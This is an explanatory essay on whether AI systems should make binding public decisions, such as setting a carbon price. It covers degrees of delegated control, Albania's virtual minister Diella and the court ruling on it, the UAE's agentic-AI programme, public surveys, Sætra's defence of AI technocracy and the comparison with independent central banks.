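# Should AI systems control major societal decisions? Climate policy, economic design and government

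## What would it mean to give an AI system control over a public decision?

Government by algorithm is the use of computer programs to make, or help make, decisions that bind the public. Tax agencies have worked towards it for decades, mostly with programs that apply fixed rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends the idea to programs that learn from data, which can be used for decisions whose rules nobody can write in advance, such as how high a tax should be, what a tonne of carbon emissions should cost, or which hospitals should get more money. Political theorists disagree about whether an AI system should ever settle such questions or only inform the people who do.

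For now, AI mostly assists those who govern. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe American insurers whose algorithms approve or refuse care under the public Medicare programme, judges who consult AI about the plain meaning of a statute, and legislative staff who use it in their offices. They conclude that people already live under government with AI, but that full government by AI is not close. The difference is who has the authority to decide. A government that delegates a decision to an AI system gives it authority to settle the matter, so its output takes effect unless someone stops it. The government can delegate all or part of a decision, and it can keep a strong power to intervene or almost none.

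### Five tasks inside one decision

A country might charge companies for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit and revise the charge each year. To do this, someone has to choose the goals, such as lower emissions and affordable heating, and weigh them against each other, because a higher price cuts emissions but also raises bills. Someone then has to predict what each possible price would do, choose the measure (here, the price itself), and carry it out by billing companies and pursuing those that do not pay.

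Engineers have long divided automated work in a similar way. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer can automate the analysis heavily and leave the selection to a person. The list applies once somebody has decided what the machine is for. In politics, people often disagree about that purpose, so a public decision requires two further tasks, choosing goals and weighing them.

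A government could delegate any of the five alone. It could have an AI system only forecast the effects of each price. It could have parliament set the price and leave an AI system to send the bills and choose which companies to audit. Or it could set the goals and let the system find and enact the price that best serves them. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) examines roughly this last arrangement. Sætra uses "technocracy" to mean a system in which technical experts have the authority to set and enact policies while a political process sets the direction of society, and he replaces the experts with AI. He does not claim that the technology of 2020 was capable enough for this role, and he grants that technical questions are also political.

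That last concession matters most for the weighing of goals, which is easy to mistake for a technical task. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016) limits what the EU's legislature may delegate to its executive, the European Commission. A law may delegate only "non-essential elements", and must itself define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. On 5 September 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on which elements are essential. According to a commentary on EU Law Live, it held that weighing conflicting interests can require political choices, and that such choices belong to the legislature. The doctrine concerns delegation to human officials, not machines. But if elected bodies may not pass this task to a commission of people, a government that passed it to software would need a special reason.

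### Turning goals into a score

A system that chooses a carbon price needs an objective function: the quantity it is built to make as large as possible. Some invented figures show how much this quantity settles. Forecasters agree that a price of €60 a tonne would leave national emissions at 100 million tonnes and cost a poor household €200 a year. A price of €90 would leave emissions at 85 million tonnes and cost the same household €320. Let the score fall by one point for every million tonnes emitted, and by *w* points for every €100 of household cost:

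- Score at €60: −100 − 2*w*
- Score at €90: −85 − 3.2*w*

The system picks the higher price whenever *w* is below 12.5. With *w* at 10, €60 scores −120 and €90 scores −117, so it picks €90. With *w* at 15, the scores are −130 and −133, so it picks €60. The forecasts and the software are the same in both cases. A minister who announces the goals "lower emissions and affordable heating" but leaves *w* to the engineers has let them decide the part that voters would argue about.

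The same gap appears in more routine decisions. Sætra suggests that AI could control traffic lights and speed limits to improve traffic flow while limiting casualties. Any such system needs a rule for how much delay to accept to prevent an injury. The technology doesn't determine the objective either. Schneier and Sanders describe a US federal programme that pays vendors who use AI to quickly reject requests for "wasteful" medical services, and they point out that AI could equally be used to approve necessary ones faster.

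Household cost is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value. The government cares about hardship, but a family that turns off its heating because of the carbon price has a small bill and a cold house, and it counts as a success in the score above. A proxy may work well for years and then fail once someone makes it a target, as measures tend to do (Goodhart's law).

Programmers do not have to write the pricing rule themselves. In reinforcement learning, they train a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a higher score. The system might set prices in a simulated economy for many thousands of years, receive a score after each year, and shift towards the choices that scored well. What it learns depends on the simulation as well as the score. If simulated companies never move their factories abroad, the system cannot learn that real ones do.

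Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it serves want or value. It is separate from skill, because a system can be excellent at raising its score and still be badly aligned if the score leaves out something people care about. A personal assistant serves one person, who can complain, while a system that sets a carbon price serves a whole population that disagrees about *w*.

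The term "agentic AI", now common in discussions of government, in the broad sense means an AI system that plans a sequence of actions and carries it out with tools, rather than only answering questions. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, reports that no definition is universally accepted and that a single report from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, identified around ten. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally reserves the term for several coordinated agents working over long periods, and calls the simpler systems "AI agents". In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group on government use says that the practical change is that a person sets the goal and the boundaries, and the system works out the steps. For the carbon price, an agentic system could collect fuel data, run the forecasts,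 draft the legal order, publish it and bill the companies. Tasks once split between separate offices, with a person passing the file between them, would become one continuous process.

### Four degrees of control

A more capable AI system need not be more autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice and measures it by how far an agent operates without its user's involvement. An agent with many powerful tools might stop to ask before it acts, while one with only a calculator might run unsupervised. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the long history of such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea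 equipment remotely.

These scales describe a user and a machine. For a public decision, a more useful scale is based on what happens legally if the responsible officials do nothing. It has four degrees of control, and the carbon price can be set under any of them.

**The system advises.** It forecasts the effects of several prices and recommends €90. The minister reads this along with advice from economists, unions and industry, and then sets a price. If the minister does nothing, the old price of €60 stays.

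**The system proposes a default.** Its €90 figure goes straight into the draft order. The minister can change the figure but must publish reasons for doing so. The order has no force without the minister's signature, so the minister still holds the authority. But accepting the figure is easier than changing it, because a change has to be justified and the minister alone will take the blame if it proves wrong.

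**The system decides, subject to a human veto.** The price becomes €90 on 1 January unless parliament objects within, say, sixty days. Full delegation begins here, because inaction puts the system's choice into effect. Article 290 offers a legal model. It allows an EU law to provide that a delegated act enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council (the member states' governments) objects within a set period, and to let either body revoke the delegation. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, and the Council only by a qualified majority, so absence and indecision both favour the act.

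**The system decides, with no practical veto.** The €90 price takes effect and nobody can realistically stop it. A statute might openly rule out a veto. More plausibly, the legal right to object remains but the means to use it disappear, because the ministry no longer employs anyone who could calculate an alternative or because the price changes so often that each objection arrives too late. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* identifies a further cause. Some systems rely on factors too complex for humans to explain, and the people supervising them may be poorly equipped to second-guess the result. One test of whether a veto works is whether parliament could find out within its sixty days why the price rose, and whether it would have another defensible figure to put in its place.

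Many writers use a shorter scale, which Danaher takes from the debate over military drones. With a human *in the loop*, the machine acts only on command. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself and a person can override it. With humans *out of the loop*, it acts without oversight or override. The middle term covers a wide range of arrangements. Danaher's example is a tax system that sorts data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials then choose to carry out or ignore. Since nothing happens until an official acts, this is closer to a default than to a veto, which an official must use to stop a decision that would otherwise take effect.

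The degree of control can also vary by task. A country might let software issue carbon bills without anyone checking each one, give parliament a veto over the yearly price, and let only people choose *w*.

### What makes a decision major

A decision is major when it binds many people, has large stakes, is hard to reverse and involves values that people disagree about. These features come in degrees. A carbon price, for example, binds a whole country and divides opinion. Parliament can change the price the next year, but some of its effects may be permanent, such as the closure of a steelworks.

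Canada has turned part of this judgement into a procedure. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores a project to automate decisions on its effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the survival of ecosystems. The score also reflects how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. It places the project at one of four impact levels, each with its own required safeguards. In an older version of the tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described decisions with little or no impact as "reversible and brief" and those with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual".

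Under section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, in Lexmea's text), an authority may issue a fully automated ruling only if a legal provision allows it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A resident's parking permit, for example, might require an address in the zone, a registered car and a paid fee. Software can check all three, and if it makes a mistake, the applicant complains and the office corrects it, with little harm to anyone else. The council made the judgements when it wrote the rule. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) write in *Germany* that this kind of automation frees officials for unusual cases and those that call for human judgement and empathy. Section 35a governs individual rulings, so it would not apply to a national carbon price, but setting that price, unlike issuing the permit, requires discretion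 every year.

Choosing the method that produces treatment refusals across Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, is a major decision even if no legislature votes on it. Each refusal looks like routine administration, but the method affects about thirty million Americans by Schneier and Sanders's count.

### Algocracy, and control without a handover

Algocracy is the usual name for government in which algorithms make the decisions or tightly constrain them. Some writers use the term only for the stronger case. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025), for example, defines it as rule by algorithms. Danaher uses it more broadly and expressly excludes the science-fiction picture of machines seizing power. Building on the work of the sociologist A. Aneesh, he compares markets, which order what people do through prices, with bureaucracies, which use laws and regulations,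 and algocracies, which use algorithms. He also likens algocracy to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, versions of which were proposed by Plato and John Stuart Mill. Both give authority to people or systems because they supposedly have a better grasp of the right outcome. Danaher argues that in the algorithmic case this threatens legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others.

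Under Danaher's wider definition, a country can become partly algocratic without legislating for it, because algorithms that select and arrange the evidence already constrain what officials can decide. Sætra uses the term "AI creep" for the gradual version, in which AI spreads almost unnoticed into one area after another until there is a technocracy of AI that nobody designed or voted for. This could happen with the carbon price even if an AI system begins only as an adviser. If its advice is good and every minister accepts its figure for ten years, the ministry may let its own forecasters go and companies may plan their investments around the system's next figure, even though the statute still describes the system as an adviser and the minister still signs off on the price.

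## How far have governments gone, and what does the public want?

Two governments have announced that AI systems would make public decisions as well as inform them. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would decide public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave itself two years to move half of its government to agentic AI. By late November 2026 both governments had reported handing over much less. A human commission still awards Albania's contracts, and the UAE's systems mostly handle renewals, payments and other routine services.

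### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for documents and services. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces the government's own count of 972,000 interactions by September of that year and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. Issuing a certificate to someone entitled to it is routine work, like issuing a parking permit.

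Tenders are harder because officials have to judge competing bids, and a lot of money can depend on the result. Rama said he would entrust the AI with all decisions on tenders and so make them "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025). The promise had an obvious appeal in Albania, which ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index. The mayor of Tirana, a former close associate of Rama, had been in pretrial detention for months on suspicion of corruption over public contracts.

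Diella's legal status was more modest than the speeches suggested. The Bulgarian article *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър* reports that President Bajram Begaj signed individual decrees for sixteen ministers but none for Diella, the supposed seventeenth. Instead, the 12 September decree that appointed Rama also made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

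His own account later changed too. In a speech for the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, which the Council of Ministers published, he said the responsible commission would still make the final decision, using information from Diella. He also said that the move to AI was at an advanced stage and that a very high percentage of the workflow no longer involved human intervention. Every step would be open to audit, he said, and anyone could review the process manually.

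On this account Diella only advises, which is the lowest of the four degrees of control, because no company gets the contract unless the commission acts. But a system that prepares everything the commission reads can have more influence than "advice" suggests. Suppose eight companies bid to resurface a road. The system rejects two for incomplete paperwork and ranks the other six, and the commissioners read only the ranking. They make the final choice, but the software has already eliminated two bidders. If the commissioners also have to justify departing from the ranking, the system is proposing a default. Rama did not say whether they would have to.

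Much also depends on whether the commissioners could redo the evaluation themselves. Rama said in the same speech that many of the failings in Albanian procurement come from a lack of expertise rather than corruption. Officials who struggled to assess a bid before will probably struggle to find a mistake in Diella's assessment. He did describe a partial remedy. The government has invested in training and moved purchasing from the ministries and main agencies to a single specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, which could build the skills that scattered offices lacked.

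Events at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, also cast doubt on the anti-corruption promise. Officials there were under house arrest in December 2025, and Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes corruption investigations involving the system's creators. The investigations do not prove corruption or show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they are relevant to the argument that software removes corruption because it cannot take a bribe. People still write the criteria, supply the data and maintain the system, and a company that once bribed a commissioner could try to bribe them instead. Rama says that everything the system produces will be traceable, but that helps only if the people who check the records are independent of those who run the system.

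### What Albania's Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

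It did so without ruling on whether the arrangement was constitutional. Radio Nacional (2026) gives the fullest account of why. The court can review "normative" acts, meaning general and abstract rules, but these provisions addressed one person, the newly appointed prime minister. It can also settle disputes between institutions over their powers, but a fifth of the members of parliament could bring such a case only by identifying a power of their own that someone had infringed, and they had not. The applicants also said that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister, but the court answered that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers or any other constitutional office.

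The court's description of Diella supports this last point. In passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges call the virtual minister an AI program with no legal capacity and no ability to act independently. The rules on who may hold office and what other posts a minister may hold therefore do not apply to it. The judges add that it is not a ministry either, since it has no organisational structure, assets or legal responsibility of its own.

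By this reasoning, the court had no ministerial appointment to review because Diella is not legally a minister, so the government may go on calling Diella a minister. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) reports that Diella's appointment and operation remain in force. But ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* rightly stresses that the judges did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

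Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they thought the court should have examined the substance, because an AI system cannot perform the constitutional function of a minister. They argued that this function requires a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought Diella's title was more than a matter of image, because it conflicts with the law on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised.

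On AI in public administration more broadly, the majority said that the constitution and statutes give public powers to particular bodies or officials, and that using a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace those powers. Rama therefore could not transfer the commission's power over tenders to Diella by announcing it. Responsibility stays with the body that holds the power, and officials may not use the technology as an excuse to avoid it.

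The court also set conditions for using AI in this way. The law must provide a clear and predictable framework, especially where the results may affect people's rights. Institutions must ensure human oversight, cybersecurity, data protection and safeguards against discrimination, and be able to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data.

The court made these statements while dismissing the case, so it did not test any actual tender against them. One judge agreed with the outcome but objected that the court had gone further than it needed to. The judge argued that the finding that the decrees addressed an individual was enough to reject the request, and that the wider analysis could obstruct later applicants if courts treat those questions as already decided. It is also unclear what would happen if parliament passed a law making Diella's ranking binding. The relevant sentence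 in the judgment concerns the use of a tool, not a change in the law, but the court's insistence on human oversight and responsibility would make such a law difficult to defend.

### The UAE's two-year target

The UAE's programme is much larger. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said AI models could already run a series of actions without human intervention, but he also called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which is a different role from making them. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* likewise describes AI as both making decisions independently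 and helping people make them.

Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports a more precise account that Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, gave in October. The government had mapped its services by the harm a wrong decision could do and found some tolerance for AI in about 70% of them. In the other 30%, the risk of a mistake was too high, and he said officials were "not even looking at them". If the 50% target uses the same count, the government would have to convert about 71% of the services it considers suitable (50 ÷ 70).

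Al Olama said there was more tolerance for autonomous decisions in low-risk services, such as some document renewals. He said riskier services need stricter oversight and compared the planned permissions to the "maker and checker" systems in banks, where one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. He also drew a "red line" at decisions that affect a person's livelihood.

That line is hard to apply to whole services. Software that automatically renews a shopkeeper's trade licence does little harm, and officials can correct most mistakes, but if it refuses a renewal, the shop could close. The restriction would work better if it applied to outcomes, so that the system could approve renewals but a person had to decide on any refusal. Tax auditing raises a similar problem, because an audit can end in a bill that ruins a small company.

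To supervise the agents, the government has built what Al Olama calls a control tower. Every federal agent must connect to it, and it logs what each agent does and how it reaches its decisions. People and other AI systems audit the logs. Such records can help investigators work out why an agent made a mistake, but they prevent harm only if someone notices in time. Yalda Aoukar, an investor, asked what happens when an agent decides too fast for a person to intervene. Al Olama and the Albanian judges agree that the institution that deployed the agent is answerable.

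### What the UAE has put into service

The UAE introduced its first federal AI agents on 20 May 2026. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) lists one to speed up purchasing, one to improve compliance checks and shorten tax audits, one to help service staff respond to customers and one to manage computer problems. These descriptions mostly concern help for officials, and they leave unclear whether the tax agent can open an audit or issue a bill without an official's approval.

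*UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reported on 30 October that some services were completing transactions while others were still in development. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments. In July Ajman, another of the seven emirates that make up the country, announced the UAE's first renewal of a trade licence by agentic AI. The system notifies the business owner before the licence expires and directs them to an assistant, which arranges a new tenancy contract if necessary and then completes the renewal.

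Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous services" in under 90 days. One of the 16 activates electricity and water, two respond to technical reports, and the other 13 rely on a system for reconciling payments. Customers may well benefit from all of them, but none involves weighing one group's interests against another's.

The number of services counted can therefore grow quickly while people still make the important decisions. What the target covers has also changed, from "sectors and services" in April to "operations, services and procedures" in the strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy also refers to models "supported by" agentic AI, which is a looser standard than autonomous decision-making.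 Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports that government bodies will use a self-assessment to help determine whether a system qualifies as agentic. Ministers have a reason to count borderline systems as agentic, because the April announcement said that their performance reviews would depend on how well and how fast they adopt the technology.

The November strategy still presents the 50% as a goal. It adds others, including at least halving the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. Checking progress on the 90% goal would require a baseline and a definition of quality. Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own words, is due in March 2027.

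Some of the programme involves policy. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) describes an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials on a part of the project that covers strategy, foresight and policies. Its slogan was "Human leads, AI enables". Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026) reports that the government launched an AI adviser to the Cabinet in September. That month, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council first used an AI platform to analyse proposals and prepare summaries before a meeting.

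AI systems thus have less control where the stakes are higher. Automatic renewals come closest to the third degree, in which the system decides subject to a human veto, because the licence is renewed unless someone steps in. A maker-and-checker arrangement is closer to a default. The Cabinet's system only advises, but its summaries could shape what ministers discuss, which is enough to count as algocracy in Danaher's wider sense. None of these reports describes an AI system making a major decision that people cannot in practice veto.

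### What surveys can show about public support

Opinion surveys find a substantial minority open to going further than governments have, but its size depends heavily on the question. *European Tech Insights*, a 2019 survey by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, asked adults in several European countries how they felt about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. About a quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than three years, so most respondents had to imagine a system unlike anything they had used. By 2026, the result is only of historical interest.

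The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs a series of international surveys about AI called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. This doesn't show a rise from the 25% in the earlier European survey, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. The European survey asked whether an AI should make decisions, while Global Dialogues asked whether it could make better ones. Someone can believe that an AI would decide better without wanting to give it the authority.

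When people are asked in a survey whether AI could make better decisions than politicians, they may say yes because they distrust politicians, even if they also think poorly of AI. A voter who rates politicians' decisions at three out of ten and an AI system's at four would say yes, yet have little confidence in either. Distrust of government is common. In the OECD's trust survey of late 2023, which covered nearly 60,000 people in 30 countries, 44% had low or no trust in their national government, while 39% had high or moderately high trust. Those answers are only about governments, so they don't show whether people would prefer AI.

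The same confusion affects a widely repeated figure of 58%. Some accounts give it as the share of people who trust an AI chatbot, others as the share who trust a chatbot more than their elected representatives. But people who trust a chatbot may trust their representatives even more. Without the original question and the distribution of answers, the figure cannot support the stronger claim, and the 36.6% result is safer evidence of how people compare AI with representatives.

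Researchers who surveyed people in the United Kingdom and Japan found that respondents were more willing to accept AI that helps politicians with their work than AI that makes decisions in their place. There are good reasons for this preference. A politician who uses AI to summarise a bill can ignore a bad summary, and voters can still remove a politician who relies on one. If the AI system casts the vote, a mistake takes effect directly and voters have nobody obvious to remove. Replacing politicians would also leave the choice of goals to the AI system.

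However, "assist" can cover very different degrees of control. Diella assists a commission, but so would a system that rejected most of the bids before the commission met, and a respondent who approves of the first may not approve of the second. Surveys would be more informative if researchers described one decision, such as a tender or a carbon price, and asked about each degree of control in turn. Even if a clear majority favored full delegation, that support might not be enough to make it legitimate.

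## What is the case for handing decisions over?

Many democracies already let unelected experts settle some major decisions. A committee at the central bank sets interest rates, for instance, and ministers usually cannot overrule it. People who want to hand decisions to AI systems would extend this practice to software, because they expect software to govern better. Their argument is strongest when it concerns one kind of decision at a time, and it has four premises:

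1. People should judge institutions mainly by their results.
2. For some decisions, an AI system would produce better results than existing institutions do.
3. A government can establish this before it gives the system control.
4. Nothing lost in the process outweighs the gain.

If all four premises are true of a decision, the government should delegate it. The system only has to do better than the ministry that does the job now. But the argument fails if any premise is false. An AI system might set excellent hospital budgets, but if nobody can find that out until it has been in charge for ten years, the government that appoints it is risking patients' care.

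The first premise bases the right to rule on results instead of votes. Open's *AI and Democracy* contrasts democratic rulers, who gain legitimacy by being elected, with an algocracy, which would gain it by delivering on social and economic goals. Most people already accept the second standard for some services, such as clean tap water, which unelected engineers provide. It works there because everyone agrees on what clean water is. A carbon price is harder to judge by its results because voters disagree about how to weigh higher heating bills against lower emissions.

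### Five reasons to expect better results

Supporters usually start by pointing out that an AI system can process far more tax returns and hospital records than a cabinet can. But it can only use what someone has recorded. If a rural clinic closes and some patients give up on treatment because the next one is two hours away, they stop appearing in the records, and demand appears to have fallen. Elected governments have other ways to find out. Van ’t Klooster's *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* sets out the usual case for leaving economic policy to them, which is that parties and public debate bring them information from many perspectives, while specialised bodies hear from a narrow circle of experts. An AI system could read letters from angry patients too, but people write such letters because they think they might change somebody's mind.

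The next reason is impartiality, since an AI system has no relatives who could profit from its decisions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in individual bail decisions, but it also cites studies in which algorithms reproduced bias and entrenched inequality.

An AI system's impartiality depends on who sets its objective. Suppose a governing party draws most of its votes from the countryside and tells an AI system to repair as many kilometres of road as possible for each euro. Rural roads are cheaper to repair, so most of the money goes to the party's voters, even though nobody interferes with the system's decisions. Sætra himself warns that putting AI in power also, in a sense, empowers the companies and individuals who create it. A written objective still has an advantage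 over a minister's private motives, because opponents can read and attack it if the government publishes it.

Supporters also expect an AI system to give more weight to the long term than a politician, who may put off a flood barrier because voters will pay for it now and benefit decades later. But how much weight it gives depends on how people set it up. Economists often reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. At 1% a year, preventing €100 million of flood damage in fifty years is worth about €61 million today. At 5%, it is worth about €9 million, so a system would build a €30 million barrier at the first rate but not at the second. A system will also learn to neglect the barrier if designers score it only on each year's results during training.

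A fourth hope is that AI could help rivals keep an agreement. Two countries that share a fishing ground would both gain if each caught less, but each suspects the other of cheating, so both overfish. If they gave an AI system the authority to set and enforce quotas, neither would have to trust the other's word. Whether this works depends on who can change the system or withdraw from it. The system adds little to an ordinary treaty if either country can withdraw whenever it dislikes its quota, but if neither can, both have to live with the quotas even when they are based on a wrong estimate of the fish stock. The countries could require joint consent for any change, but then a country that benefits from a mistake could block the correction.

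Speed is the most direct argument for giving an AI system authority, because waiting for a minister to sign off on its decisions uses up the time it saves. (Governments may also delegate to keep up with faster rivals, but that pressure is not evidence that AI decides better.) Sætra suggests that AI could detect disease outbreaks and keep adjusting the response to suit a society's tolerance for risk and the economic cost. But he also points out that Covid-19 caused problems for many machine-learning models because they had learned from normal behaviour, so an emergency that requires fast decisions can also make AI unreliable.

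Governments can plan for this to some extent. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) recommends deciding in advance what happens when a disaster pushes an independent agency to the limits of its powers. For example, elected politicians could extend those powers temporarily. Similarly, a health system might have authority to close an airport for 24 hours, after which it would reopen unless a minister renewed the closure.

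### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

Sætra's 2020 paper is the fullest academic statement of the case. He starts without assuming that democracy is valuable in itself, because on that assumption any challenge to democracy would count as bad before anyone had examined it. He thinks an open comparison could also strengthen democracy by showing why it is good.

His argument has three premises. First, a society should evaluate policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. Second, it should implement the policies that best satisfy those values. Third, AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas, including "complex societal and macroeconomic issues". He provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to discover and enact policy.

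Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" to separate the political question from the technical one. A society finds the box and does not know where it came from. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns decisions. In rigorous tests it significantly outperforms human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reasons, even after it has returned a decision. Sætra answers five objections, about participation, legitimacy, morality, transparency and accountability, and argues that the society has good reason to use the box.

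He also expects a benefit that critics of technocracy rarely consider, which is that more people might take part in politics if it dealt only with fundamental values and they did not have to master tax law. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer. Sætra would hand decisions over only if a political process still set society's direction and there were ways to supervise the AI, step in when it fails and scale back its use.

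The thought experiment assumes a government can establish in advance that the system is better than experts, which is a large assumption. To find that the box "outperforms" experts, someone has to score its decisions, and the score depends on the weight given to each goal, like *w* in the carbon-price example. People who disagree about the weights will also disagree about how good the box is. The tests would be more persuasive for a narrow task with an agreed goal, such as predicting which bridges need repair.

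Sætra writes that readers can consider the paper "null and void" if AI never becomes better than people at making policy. Whether it has done so is a matter for experiments. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that societies always contain some technocracy and some democracy, but that people should be "wary of trying to go all out".

### The precedent of central banks

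Independent central banks show that a democracy can give up day-to-day control of a major decision in the hope of better results. The classic reason is a problem of trust. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2%. As an election approaches, it is tempted to cut interest rates, because cheaper loans create jobs quickly and prices rise only later. Companies and unions see this coming and set prices and wages as if inflation will be 5%, which helps cause the inflation the government promised to prevent. If officials who never face an election set the rates, the promise is easier to believe.

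The officials receive a great deal of power. Van ’t Klooster cites an estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the US central bank's target rate cuts industrial production by 4.3% over two years. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It chose to tolerate higher prices rather than raise interest rates, arguing that raising them would have put 250,000 more people out of work. In effect, the committee chose its own *w* when it weighed prices against jobs.

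Central bank mandates often leave political choices open. The US Federal Reserve has to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but its mandate gives no guidance on what to do when these conflict. The European Central Bank must put price stability first and then support the EU's general economic policies. Its powers grew after the 2008 financial crisis, but its mandate barely changed. By the end of 2018 it had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds, mostly government debt but also the debt of oil companies, carmakers and a budget airline. Van ’t Klooster accepts that elected governments may delegate political choices to experts if they can justify doing so, but he thinks the old justifications don't cover what central banks now do. A government that delegated to an AI system would face the same risk that the task would grow beyond what the original reasons for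 delegating it could justify.

Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets stricter conditions. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that expertise alone cannot justify an independent agency, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. The need to make a believable promise about a widely supported goal can justify one. The legislature must state the goal clearly enough for the public to monitor it, and the agency must not make big choices about basic values or who gains and loses.

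These conditions exclude much of what enthusiasts would like AI to decide. Tucker cites tax and social security as policies that involve big distributional choices, and says support for environmental policy is too divided. Politicians would therefore still set any carbon price. If the main parties agreed on a firm limit for national emissions, an agency could perhaps adjust the price to meet it. Even then, parliament would first have to decide how to compensate households that cannot afford to heat their homes.

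Elected politicians can also take the power back, although not easily. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause" (The Korea Herald, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay while she contests her dismissal. The majority wrote that any change to this protection "must come from Congress" (Mueller, *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*, 2026). But the protection has weak points. The court gave little detail about what counts as cause, and on the same day it removed similar protection from the heads of other agencies (AP, *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026).

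The comparison with AI fails in several ways. One is that an AI system could be changed much faster than a governor can be removed. Trump tried to remove just one governor, Cook, and she was still in office ten months later. A company that supplies an AI system could change how the system makes every decision with one overnight update. To give the system anything like a governor's independence, the law would have to control who can retrain it, change its objective, replace it or switch it off.

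Central bankers also have personal reasons to keep their promises. Tucker's theory relies on their desire for the respect of their profession and the public, which they earn by delivering what the legislature asked for. An AI system has no career to protect, so its reliability has to come from its training and the people who control it. A government therefore cannot copy the legal form of a central bank and expect the same behaviour.

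Tucker also wants each member of a committee to have one vote, partly because this reveals disagreement. If a committee splits five to four, the public learns that the decision was close, whereas a single AI system produces just one figure. A government could run several systems and publish their differences, but systems that learned from similar data might well make the same mistake.

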